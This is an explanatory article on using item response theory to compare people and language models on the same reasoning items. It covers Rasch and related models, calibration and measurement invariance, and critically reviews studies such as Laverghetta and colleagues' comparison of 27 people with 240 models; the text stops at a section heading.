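# Comparing language models with people on the same reasoning items, using item response theory

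## What item response theory measures and how people and models can be compared

Item response theory is a branch of test statistics that uses right and wrong answers to jointly estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Psychometricians, who specialize in mental measurement, developed it in the 1950s and 1960s for human exams. Since 2021, researchers have also fitted it to the answers of people and language models on the same reasoning questions, to learn whether the same questions are hard for both groups and whether both groups' scores can be placed on one scale.

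Part of the interest is practical. Developing an important examination means piloting it on hundreds or thousands of people, and Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, investigate whether language models could take the place of those volunteers. Other researchers want to know where a program stands among people. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, built a test for that purpose out of human answers. (The literature uses "model" both for a statistical formula, as in "Rasch model", and for a trained program. The context nearly always settles which.)

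### What is wrong with percent correct

Item response theory starts from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. An item is a single test question, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A respondent can be a person, a trained language model, one run of such a model, or a model playing the part of a person. The example here is an invented table of six respondents and five items.

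| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A respondent's score depends on which items the test includes. Respondent C gets 60 percent on the full test, but the same answers would earn 100 percent on a test of items 1 to 3 and 33 percent on a test of items 3 to 5. An item's success rate also depends on who answers it. Item 2 has a success rate of 67 percent in the whole group, 100 percent among A, B and C, and 33 percent among D, E and F.

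So a percentage score depends on both the respondent and the test, and an item's success rate depends on both the item and the group answering it. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, trace this point to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who argued in 1953 that ability is more fundamental than any test score because it does not depend on which questions the examiner chose.

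Classical test theory, the older approach, still uses the percentages, and often works well. It measures an item's difficulty by the proportion correct, the share of a group that answers the item correctly. (A high value means an easy item, so some authors call it "facility".) It measures an item's quality by the item-total correlation, the correlation between scores on the item and scores on the whole test. Item 3 in the table has an item-total correlation of 0.80, so those who get it right tend to do well overall. Item 5 has a correlation of zero, which falls to about −0.37 when the analyst leaves the item's own point out of the total. Examiners would probably rewrite or drop item 5.

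The inter-item correlation compares two items. It is 0.71 for items 2 and 3 and −0.33 for items 3 and 5. A high value suggests that the two items draw on the same skill. All three statistics are easy to compute and need few assumptions, and studies of language models still report them. But Hambleton and Jones stress that the statistics hold for the group tested, and are most useful when that group resembles the population the test is meant for. It is not clear that a collection of language models is a sample of any population comparable to the pupils in a school year.

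### The Rasch model and its two extensions

Item response theory separates the respondent from the item by giving each its own term in an equation. The simplest version bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and the probability of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, the probability is one half. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A respondent one logit above an item has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73.

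For three items at difficulties −1, 0 and 1, the formula gives these chances:

| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| θ = 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The respondents are two logits apart in every column, but the gap in percentage points is 22 on the easiest item and 46 on the hardest. The number of points by which a model beats people therefore depends heavily on which items are in the test, even when the model and the people answer all of them.

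The item characteristic curve plots the chance of success against θ. It is S-shaped, close to 0 when θ is far below b, close to 1 when θ is far above b, and steepest at b. In the Rasch model, every item has the same curve, shifted left or right.

Real items differ in more than position. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability near b:

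$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

If an item has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2, respondents with abilities θ = 0 and θ = 2 have chances of 0.12 and 0.88 of answering correctly, so a single answer helps an examiner a good deal in distinguishing them. With a = 0.5, the chances are 0.38 and 0.62, and the answer helps much less.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter c, the chance that a respondent of very low ability answers correctly:

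$$P(\text{right}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Someone who guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time, so c = 0.25. With a = 1, a respondent at θ = 0 then has a chance of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 0.45, on the item at b = 1, compared with 0.27 in the table. The curve levels off at 0.25 instead of 0, and the chance at θ = b is 0.625 instead of 0.5. The usual description of difficulty, as the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of success, therefore holds only when guessing is ignored.

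Many older texts multiply a by a constant of 1.7, so their published parameters can give different results in the formula above. Harris (1989) uses this constant in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* and calculates a 0.47 chance of a correct answer for a respondent at θ = 1 on an item with a = 1.12, b = 1.21 and c = 0.12. With the same values, the formula above gives 0.51.

Harris also gives two ways to interpret such a probability. Either about 47 of 100 examinees at θ = 1 will get the item right, or one examinee at θ = 1 will get about 47 of 100 similar items right. The choice hardly matters for examinations, but it matters more for language models because a single model can report a probability for its answer, and a researcher then has to decide whose probability that is.

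Respondents with nearly the same ability can get different scores. In data that Harris generated from known abilities, a respondent with an ability of −0.47 answered seven of 14 items correctly, and one with an ability of −0.45 answered five.

The choice of formula depends partly on taste and partly on sample size. Under the Rasch model, the total score carries all the information about ability, so respondents with equal totals get equal estimates. Under the larger models, the estimate also depends on which items a respondent got right. Lalor and colleagues found people in their data who had more right answers than others but a lower estimated ability. Estimating the extra parameters requires more data. Harris cites minimums of roughly 200 respondents for a program that fits the Rasch model and 1,000 for a program that can fit all three. Those figures are for 1980s software, but they help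 explain why studies with a few dozen people choose the Rasch model.

All three formulas require two strong assumptions. The first is that a single ability underlies the answers to all the items. The second, local independence, is that once ability is known, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Harris says that realistic tests seldom if ever meet the first assumption, so in practice the question is whether a set of answers comes close enough to meeting it.

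### Estimation

Both θ and the item parameters have to be estimated from the table of answers. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) and *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) both describe the usual method, marginal maximum likelihood. It estimates the item parameters first, assuming that abilities in the group follow a normal distribution. For any candidate set of item parameters, one can compute the probability of a respondent's string of right and wrong answers at each ability, then average over the distribution. The best item parameters maximize the product of these averages across all respondents. Software finds them by expectation-maximization, which uses the current item parameters to compute how likely each ability is for each respondent, refits the items using those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the estimates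 stop changing. The method then estimates each respondent's ability with the item parameters held fixed.

Estimating item parameters from a group's answers is called calibration, and the resulting scale depends on that group. Lalor and colleagues point out that an estimated ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the population that supplied the answers. Calibration fails at the extremes. An item that every respondent gets right could have any sufficiently low difficulty, so Harris's software returned no estimate for such items. This is a problem when the respondents are strong language models and the items are easy.

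### Why two calibrations do not share a zero

The Rasch formula contains θ and b only through their difference. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each chance in the table unchanged, so the answers cannot determine where zero is. In the two-parameter and three-parameter models, they cannot determine the size of the unit either, since one can multiply θ and b by any factor and divide a by the same factor. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) states the general rule that, for banks of test questions that grow over the years, each period's answers determine the scale only up to its origin and unit. Analysts choose the scale by convention, most often by giving the calibrating group an average ability of 0.

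Setting the average ability to 0 is harmless when analyzing one group but can mislead when comparing two. Suppose people have an average ability of 0, and their answers give three items difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Suppose also that a set of language models, all equally able for simplicity, answers the same items correctly with probabilities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73. Software that calibrates on the models alone will also set their average ability to 0, so it will place the items at −3, −2 and −1. The human difficulties and the model difficulties (the estimates from each group's answers alone) correlate perfectly, because adding a constant to every value does not change a correlation. But we cannot tell from the answers whether the models are two logits abler than the people, or are no abler and every item happens to be two logits easier for them, because both explanations predict exactly the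 same answers.

A shift in only some of the items sounds less far-fetched than a shift in all of them, and it is just as ambiguous. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five Rasch items and two groups. Three items work identically in both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth item works identically in both groups will conclude that the first three are 0.8 logits too hard for that group, that the fourth is 0.2 logits too hard, and that the group's average ability is 0.8 logits higher than it is. Collecting more answers to these items would not reveal the mistake, however many were collected.

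Two separate calibrations must be linked before their results can be compared on one scale. Examiners usually link them through people who took both tests, or through anchor items, which appear in both tests and are assumed to work the same way in both groups. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links separately calibrated parts of a large benchmark for language models by having the same models answer every part. People and models cannot be linked this way because no respondent belongs to both groups, so the link has to come from the items. Both groups answer identically worded items, but using these as anchors assumes that at least some of them work the same way for people and models, which is much of what the researchers set out to discover.

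### Measurement invariance

The condition the anchors have to meet is called measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition, which he credits to Mellenbergh:

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

F is the probability distribution of the answers x, w is the respondent's standing on the trait behind the answers, and v is group membership. The equation has to hold for every combination of x, w and v. Once the trait is known, group membership gives no further information about the answers. For a right-or-wrong item, this means that a person and a language model of equal ability have the same chance of answering correctly, whatever that ability is.

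A test can be invariant between two groups even if one is far abler and gets far more items right. Invariance between two groups does not guarantee invariance when those groups are divided further. Meredith notes that a test may be invariant between the sexes but not once the analyst also splits them by age. Similarly, items that work the same way for people and for a mixed set of language models might still work differently for one family of those models.

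A person and a language model might do equally well on fifty newly written items, so their estimated abilities agree. The fifty-first item comes from an old textbook, and the model's training text included the page with the answer. The model is nearly certain to get this item right, while the person has an even chance. When test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering a particular item correctly, psychometricians call it differential item functioning, and they have many procedures for detecting it.

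In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) treat invariance as the central issue. They compare giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. They argue first that the item parameters may not apply to the model, because they come from a human population to which it does not belong. Second, even if the parameters did match, the trait is an abstraction from human behavior and may have no counterpart in a model.

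The point about parameters can be tested, and some of the studies in this field do so. The point about traits is harder to settle with data. It also applies more strongly to personality, from which Sühr and colleagues take their worked example, than to an ability that can be defined by the problems it solves. Still, they seem right about where the burden of proof lies, because a human-calibrated test will return a score for any respondent, and the score alone doesn't show whether it means what it would mean for a person.

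### A reasoning item, and how a model answers it

Many of the studies use natural language inference, a format that suits people and programs equally. An item consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the respondent says how they stand to each other. The answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it settles nothing. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, offer this pair:

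- Premise: "My dog needs to be walked."
- Hypothesis: "My dogs need to be walked."

They count it as a contradiction because the premise implies that the speaker has one dog. A stricter reader could argue that someone with three dogs might say the same about one of them, which would make the pair neutral. Such disagreements are common. Lalor and colleagues had close to 1,000 online workers label each of 180 pairs from a standard collection, and on 28 percent of the pairs no label won two thirds of the votes. A "wrong" answer on such an item is one that disagrees with the answer key, so some of the difficulty a study records is doubt about whether the key is right.

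Lalor and colleagues tested for guessing and needed no guessing parameter for any of the 124 pairs that passed their checks, although three labels would suggest a value of about a third. Most of those pairs were easy for the workers, so perhaps too few respondents had low enough ability to show where the curve levels off.

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing. Most of the models in these studies use a neural network design called the transformer. Its central operation, attention, weighs how much each word in a passage bears on the others. Lalor and colleagues scored a system of an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), and Laverghetta and colleagues included 57 LSTMs among their 240 models. Researchers can train a model further on labeled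 pairs until it outputs one of the three labels, as Laverghetta and colleagues did with most of theirs. With a chatbot, they can ask the question in words and score the reply.

Researchers can also use the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options instead of its written reply. Säuberli and colleagues instruct a model to answer a multiple-choice item with a single letter, then take the raw scores it assigns to A, B, C and D as its first output. (Machine-learning papers call these scores logits, but they are unrelated to the logits that measure ability.) The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Because models tend to favor certain positions in a list, Säuberli and colleagues ask each question four times, with each option appearing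 once in each position, and average the results.

They also found that large models put nearly all the probability on one option, far more than any class of students would. To correct for this, they divided the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the probabilities above into 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16.

Harris's two readings both apply to a probability of 0.43. It can be the share of an imaginary class that gets the item right, or the chance that one imaginary student of a certain ability gets it right. Säuberli and colleagues use the class reading for their classical analysis and the single-student reading for their item response analysis.

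### Four ways to compare people with models

The studies follow four designs.

- Separate calibrations. Researchers estimate the difficulty of the same items once from human answers and once from model answers, then correlate the two lists. A high correlation is evidence that both groups find the same items relatively hard; it cannot show which group is abler, and a low one may only mean that there were too few respondents for steady estimates.
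- A human-calibrated scale. Researchers estimate the item parameters from people, hold them fixed, and score the language model as if it were one more examinee. The result places the model among people, provided the items are invariant.
- Joint analysis. Researchers put both groups' answers into one analysis and look for items on which people and models of equal ability have different chances. They can say which items depart from the rest, but only relative to the items, or the assumptions, that they used as a link.
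- Simulated test takers. Researchers prompt or train a language model to answer as a human of a given kind or level would, and check its answers against those of real people. Success would justify using the model to pilot new items of a similar sort, whether or not it reaches its answers in anything like the way people do.

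## The first comparison, of 27 people with 240 language models

The first study to compare people with transformers on the same reasoning items calibrated the items separately for each group. It took this method from an earlier study of simpler networks, *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, by Lalor, Wu and Yu. They wanted difficulty estimates for neural network training sets, which can contain hundreds of thousands of items. No group of people could answer that many, so they asked whether an "artificial crowd" of networks could answer them instead.

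They already had answers from about 1,000 online workers on each of two tasks, natural language inference and deciding whether a phrase from a movie review is positive or negative. For each task they trained 1,000 LSTMs. Copies of the same network would give much the same answers, so they trained each one on a different random portion of the data and replaced some of the correct labels with wrong ones. Networks with less data and more wrong labels performed worse, which gave the group a range of abilities. Then they fitted one Rasch model to the people's answers and another to the networks' answers, and compared the two lists of item difficulties using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists put the items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

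The correlation was 0.41 for inference and 0.33 for movie reviews. A second crowd, made from a more complex network with an added memory, reached 0.50 and 0.39. Agreement among people was much higher. When Lalor, Wu and Yu split the workers into two halves and calibrated each half separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99 on both tasks. On the inference items, an item's human and network rankings differed by about 40 places on average, compared with about 60 for two unrelated rankings of 180 items.

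Some of the disagreements are easy to understand. The answer key labels the premise "Two dogs playing in snow" and the hypothesis "A cat sleeps on floor" as a contradiction. This was the easiest item for the LSTMs, but it ranked 168th for people because many of them chose "neutral", perhaps reasoning that a cat can sleep indoors while dogs play outside. A review that recommends a film with just the words "Anthony. Hopkins." was the ninth easiest item for people, who know the actor, but ranked 103rd for the LSTMs, which had no positive word as a clue.

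Lalor, Wu and Yu expected more sophisticated networks, such as the early transformer BERT, to come closer to people. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) ran a comparison that could test this expectation in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, though they themselves wanted to reduce the piloting of new tests.

### Items, models and people

The items came from GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of language tasks for testing programs. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included a diagnostic test of 1,100 inference items, each tagged with the features of language it tests. Wang, Singh and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, edited each one to make a pair, and used every pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen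 a hummingbird", but the second sentence does imply the first, so the pair supplies one neutral item and one entailment. The items are hard enough that even experts make mistakes. Six language-processing researchers labeled 100 of them and averaged 0.80 on a measure that gives 1 for a perfect match with the key and 0 for guessing.

Laverghetta and colleagues kept 811 items that belonged to a single category and chose seven of the 20 categories:

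- lexical entailment, which turns on relations between words (a dog is an animal but not a cat)
- quantifiers, such as "all" and "some"
- propositional structure, meaning "and", "or", "if" and the like
- richer logical structure, mostly reasoning about time and number
- prepositional phrases
- world knowledge
- morphological negation.

The last category's name is misleading, because the category covers negation in general. In GLUE, the name refers to words formed from their opposites, such as "unaffordable", but Laverghetta and colleagues added ordinary negation and double negation to the category.

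They picked these seven categories because training raised the models' scores on them the most, and from each they drew 15 items at random, five for each of the three labels, to give to people. Choosing categories this way is sensible because it avoids those where every model guesses. But it limits the results to kinds of reasoning the models could learn, and the models might have looked worse in categories where they made no progress.

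The 240 models were 183 transformers and 57 LSTMs. The transformers came from ten families, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, in smaller and larger sizes. To get a wide spread of ability, Laverghetta and colleagues varied both pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on labeled pairs from four mixtures of inference collections. Some models had both stages, some had only one, and some had neither and answered with their initial random settings. The researchers also pretrained a BERT model from scratch and counted saved copies from different points in its training as separate respondents. They call each trained model an "individual", though models that share a design and much of their training data are hardly independent.

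The human respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers answer surveys without reading them, and their answers look a lot like those of an honest worker who finds the items hard. Laverghetta and colleagues wanted to remove the workers who didn't read the items but keep the honest low scorers, because a sample of only high scorers would understate how much people differ.

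The researchers began with up to 200 workers, who answered five attention checks. These were inference items from another collection, and on each one at least 90 percent of 100 earlier annotators had agreed with the answer key. Up to 45 workers then answered the negation items, up to 36 did lexical entailment and prepositional phrases, and up to 27 did quantifiers and propositional structure. Those who passed that phase did the last two categories. Every answer needed a short written justification. The researchers rejected anyone who scored below 40 percent in a phase, and anyone between 40 and 60 percent who missed more than a quarter of the attention checks. They then read the justifications of everyone left. Some workers had written only "good" or "nice", and some had apparently pasted in text from other websites.

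This left 27 people. The procedure probably removed careless workers, since those with poor justifications generally scored at or below chance. But guessing among three labels gives a score of about 33 percent, so a cutoff at 40 percent will also have removed some honest workers who were struggling. Everyone had to pass the negation phase to reach the other phases, so the 27 were partly selected for doing well on negation.

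### Results by category

Laverghetta and colleagues calculated the proportion of people, of transformers and of LSTMs that answered each item correctly, and compared the groups using Spearman's correlation. They then fitted a separate Rasch model to each group and compared the item difficulties using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely paired values follow a straight line. The table gives the correlation of each type of network with people.

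| Category | Proportion correct (Spearman): transformers | Proportion correct (Spearman): LSTMs | Rasch difficulty (Pearson): transformers | Rasch difficulty (Pearson): LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical entailment | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Quantifiers | 0.57 | −0.22 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Propositional structure | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| World knowledge | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
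| Prepositional phrases | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Richer logical structure | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Morphological negation | −0.28 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The transformers' difficulties resemble the human ones at least moderately in five categories, but very little in richer logical structure and negation. The LSTMs match people less well nearly everywhere, which fits the prediction from 2019. On Rasch difficulty, though, they match people better than the transformers do for prepositional phrases and world knowledge, which Laverghetta and colleagues find interesting. They also repeated the proportion-correct comparison for each transformer family separately. Most families stayed close to the overall figure, but RoBERTa came much closer to people on negation than any other family.

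### How much 15 items can show

Every coefficient in the table rests on 15 items, which is very few. The usual way to get a margin of error for a Pearson correlation r over n items is Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 15 items the standard error is 0.29. For r = 0.61, the value for both quantifiers and propositional structure, z is 0.71. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.14 to 1.27, which converts back to a 95 percent interval of 0.14 to 0.86 for the correlation, so the true value could be anything from negligible to excellent. For richer logical structure, where r = 0.16, the interval is −0.38 to 0.62. Each estimate falls inside the other's interval, and a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.18, so one can't conclude from these data that transformers resemble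 people more on quantifiers than on richer logical structure.

The correlation of 0.88 for lexical entailment is better supported, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.96. The other six Rasch correlations vary about as much as chance would produce if the true correlation were 0.43 in all of them.

Results from a group of random guessers, which Laverghetta and colleagues added to the study, show the same thing without a formula. The group's proportions correct correlated with the human ones purely by chance, at 0.42 for prepositional phrases, 0.41 for quantifiers and −0.37 for richer logical structure.

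Even the intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 15 items as independent. Wang and colleagues deliberately built groups of nearly identical pairs and used each pair in both directions, so a random draw of 15 may include related items that a respondent would tend to get all right or all wrong. They also advise against comparing a model's scores across categories, because the choice of examples within each one is somewhat arbitrary. The same caution seems to apply to correlations, since a category whose 15 items happen to range from trivial to very hard will tend to give a higher correlation than one whose items are all of medium difficulty.

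Having only 27 people also limits how high the agreement can be. The 0.99 agreement in 2019 was between halves of about 500 workers. If sampling error grows in the usual way as groups shrink, two groups of 27 people would agree at only about 0.87 on the inference items from that study. Even a perfect model of human difficulty would therefore score below 1 here, and lower still in a category where people hardly differ.

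The proportion-correct columns separate the categories more clearly. With a slightly larger standard error to allow for ranks, the interval for propositional structure runs from 0.79 to 0.98 and the one for negation from −0.70 to 0.29, so they are far from overlapping. Oddly, the same answers barely separate the categories in the other analysis, and the explanation for the difference has little to do with item response theory.

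### Why Rasch difficulty ranks items as proportion correct does

When every respondent answers every item, the Rasch model must put the items in exactly the order that proportion correct does. At the marginal maximum likelihood estimates, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each difficulty is zero, which for item i works out as

$$s_i = \sum_j E_j\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}\right]$$

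Here s_i is the number of respondents who got item i right. The sum runs over all respondents, and E_j is an average over the abilities that respondent j might have, given j's total score. The fitted model's expected number of right answers on an item must therefore equal the observed number.

The right-hand side falls as b_i rises, because harder items get fewer right answers. It depends on the item only through b_i, since every sum includes the same respondents with the same spread of possible abilities. So an item with more right answers than another must have a lower difficulty, and items with equal counts must have equal difficulties.

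A Spearman correlation between human and model Rasch difficulties would therefore give the same values as the proportion-correct columns. For prepositional phrases, it would again be 0.86. The 0.48 in the table comes from switching to Pearson's correlation.

An invented example shows how far apart the two coefficients can be. Suppose people and two groups of models produce these difficulties for five items:

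| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Spearman with people | Pearson with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | | |
| Models A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Models B | −4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

For Models A, the items have the same order of difficulty as for people, but the spacing between them differs, which lowers Pearson's correlation. Models B reverse the order of four of the five items, but the remaining item is extremely easy for both them and people, which is enough to bring Pearson's correlation close to 1.

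With only 27 people, the estimates are also least precise for very easy and very hard items. Going from 13 right answers out of 27 to 14 shifts an item by about 0.15 on the logit scale, while going from 25 to 26 shifts it by about 0.73. One person's slip on an easy item can therefore move its estimate nearly five times as much as a slip on an item of middling difficulty. A few such items may explain the low Pearson correlation for prepositional phrases and the high one for lexical entailment, where Spearman's correlation is only 0.62.

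This makes the LSTMs' two wins much less interesting. By rank correlation, the transformers lead by 0.86 to 0.47 on prepositional phrases and by 0.79 to 0.46 on world knowledge. The LSTMs lead only on Pearson's correlation, and the intervals overlap heavily there. For prepositional phrases, the intervals run from 0.27 to 0.89 for the LSTMs and from −0.04 to 0.80 for the transformers.

*Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) compares Rasch difficulty with percent correct as ways of choosing training data, and finds them very similar but "not exactly the same". Lalor, Wu and Yu attribute the difference to which particular items each respondent got right. In a Rasch model with complete answers, this can't change the order of the items, because only the totals enter the calculation. The small gaps they saw more likely came from approximations in the fitting or chance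 differences between training runs.

Unlike a ranking by raw percentages, item response theory can calibrate items when different respondents have answered different ones. It also gives a particular respondent's chance of success on a particular item and a margin of error for each ability, and it lets an analyst check whether the items fit the model. With a discrimination parameter, it can even put the items in a different order, because an item with a lower difficulty can have fewer right answers. In a group whose abilities are all near 0, about 27 percent will get an item right if its difficulty is 2 and its discrimination 0.5, but only 12 percent if its difficulty is 1 and its discrimination 2. Laverghetta and colleagues used none of these features. They fitted the Rasch model, which was reasonable with 27 people, and took only the difficulties from it.

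### Clusters and item quality

They examined several properties, including difficulty and whether items that go together for people also go together for models. For each group of respondents, they used the correlations between items to sort a category's items into clusters, putting together items that the same respondents tended to get right. Fifteen items make 105 pairs. The researchers scored each pair 1 if its two items shared a cluster and 0 if not, then correlated the human list of scores with the list from each other group.

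For transformers, the correlations ranged from 0.18 for negation to 0.51 for propositional structure, and all but the one for negation were statistically significant. For LSTMs, the correlations were near zero or negative in every category except negation, where they reached 0.40. Surprisingly, transformers and people grouped the items on richer logical structure in similar ways (0.46) but agreed little on which of them were hard.

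These results are weaker than their p-values suggest. The p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats the 105 pairs of items as independent observations, which they aren't, because each item appears in 14 pairs. A fairer test would shuffle the item labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a result at least as strong. The clusters also overlap somewhat with difficulty, so they may partly reflect a division into easy and hard items. Two items can correlate strongly only if similar numbers of people get them right. If 95 percent answer one item correctly and 50 percent the other, the correlation can't exceed 0.23, however closely related the skills are.

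Two other properties did not carry over. The item-total correlations from human answers matched those from language models no better than they matched random guessing. The models also failed to predict the average correlation between items, either within categories or in random subsets. Laverghetta and colleagues say that more work is needed to explain both failures.

This is a serious gap for test designers, because they use the item-total correlation to find badly written items. Still, the failure may be due more to the small sample of people than to the models. When 25 of 27 people get an item right, its item-total correlation depends on the overall scores of the two who got it wrong. Human correlations that unstable would be hard to predict by any method.

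### The failure on negation

Transformers did worst on negation on all three measures. Laverghetta and colleagues offer two reasons. People averaged above 90 percent on these items, so their answers varied little, while the models averaged 55 percent. Earlier research had also found that transformers have trouble with negation.

The lack of variation alone could explain the result. At 90 percent accuracy, fewer than three of the 27 people miss an average item. Even if all 15 items were equally easy for people in general, chance would leave some with 27 right answers and others with 23 or 24. The human ranking of the items would then reflect only chance, and models could match it only by luck. So a correlation near zero doesn't show that models and people find different negation items hard, because people may have found none of them hard.

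The gap in accuracy is better evidence of a difference, since both groups faced the same kind of item, but its size is harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately included models without pretraining, without fine-tuning, or without either. If the 55 percent is an average over all the models, it partly reflects how many weak ones they included. The human average comes from people who had passed a screening on these same items.

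Independent evidence supports the idea that transformers of this period had trouble with negation, and that handling it takes more than one skill. In *Developmental Negation Processing in Transformer Language Models*, Laverghetta and Licato (2022) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and two related models on about 730,000 inference items without any negation. They then tested the models on seven kinds of negation that psychologists distinguish in children's speech. Most models did best on labeling ("That is not a dog") and possession ("I don't have one") and poorly on rejection ("I don't want it"). Further training on one kind helped with that kind but, in most of the models, did little for the others. A single figure for 15 mixed negation items may therefore average over largely unrelated skills. Some later models still have trouble with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou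 and colleagues (2026) found that small open-weight models were right on 45 to 58 percent of negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97 percent of the same prompts without the negation.

### Two readings of the same data

Laverghetta and colleagues published the study twice, in 2021 for computational linguists and in 2022 for the Psychometric Society. Both versions report the same 27 people, 240 models and correlations, but their abstracts differ. In the 2021 abstract, they wrote that transformers predict human properties "consistently well in certain categories but consistently poorly in others". In the 2022 abstract, they wrote that transformers predict the human data well across most categories, and suggested that models could supply human-like data "without the need for extensive human trials". In the 2022 paper's conclusion, they also raised the possibility of using models as simulated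 test takers. Laverghetta (2023) made a stronger claim in a doctoral dissertation with further experiments, *A Psychometric Analysis of Natural Language Inference Using Transformer Language Models*, writing that language models "can reliably predict" how inference items will behave with people.

"Most categories" is a fair count, since the transformers' correlations were statistically significant in five of seven categories by proportion correct and in four by Rasch difficulty. Replacing human trials is a much larger step, because separate calibrations don't show how hard an item will be for people in absolute terms, and item quality did not carry over from models to people at all. The 2022 version also repeats the warning that 27 people is a small sample by psychometric standards.

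The 2021 wording seems to me the better summary, though "consistently" is generous for 15 items per category.

Rank correlations of 0.8 or 0.9 would already be useful for modest purposes, such as putting draft items into a rough order before a pilot, but it is hard to know when to expect them. Nothing in the models' answers indicated that the prediction would fail for negation. Laverghetta and colleagues discovered this from people's answers.

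## Larger studies that correlate human and model difficulty

Correlations over only 15 items are unreliable. Later studies use hundreds or thousands of items, so their margins of error are far smaller. A correlation of 0.30 over 667 items, for example, has a 95 percent interval of about 0.23 to 0.37. However, these studies lack individual human answers. Exam boards seldom publish them, so most of the researchers take each item's human difficulty from published statistics and collect answers or ratings only from models. These data are enough to correlate human and model difficulties but not to fit one item response model to both groups, and none of the studies below does so.

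Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, made the broadest comparison. They took 21 models, from small open ones such as Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and four sets of exam items:

- 667 items from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each tried out on more than 300 medical students
- 793 reading items from Cambridge English exams, with difficulties from item response theory
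- 1,338 reading and writing items from the SAT, an American college admission test, with the labels easy, medium and hard
- 1,385 SAT mathematics items with the same three labels.

Each model had two roles. As an observer, it saw an item with the correct answer and rated how hard the item was. As an actor, it answered the item without seeing the correct answer. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model to the right and wrong answers of all 21 models to estimate how difficult each item was for the models. A model's ratings can differ from the difficulty it has with the items, just as an experienced teacher can know which questions pupils will miss without finding any of them hard.

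The table shows Spearman's correlation with human difficulty in each role.

| | Medicine | Cambridge reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers, average of 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Observers, best single model | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Actors, all 21 models together | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

### Models as observers

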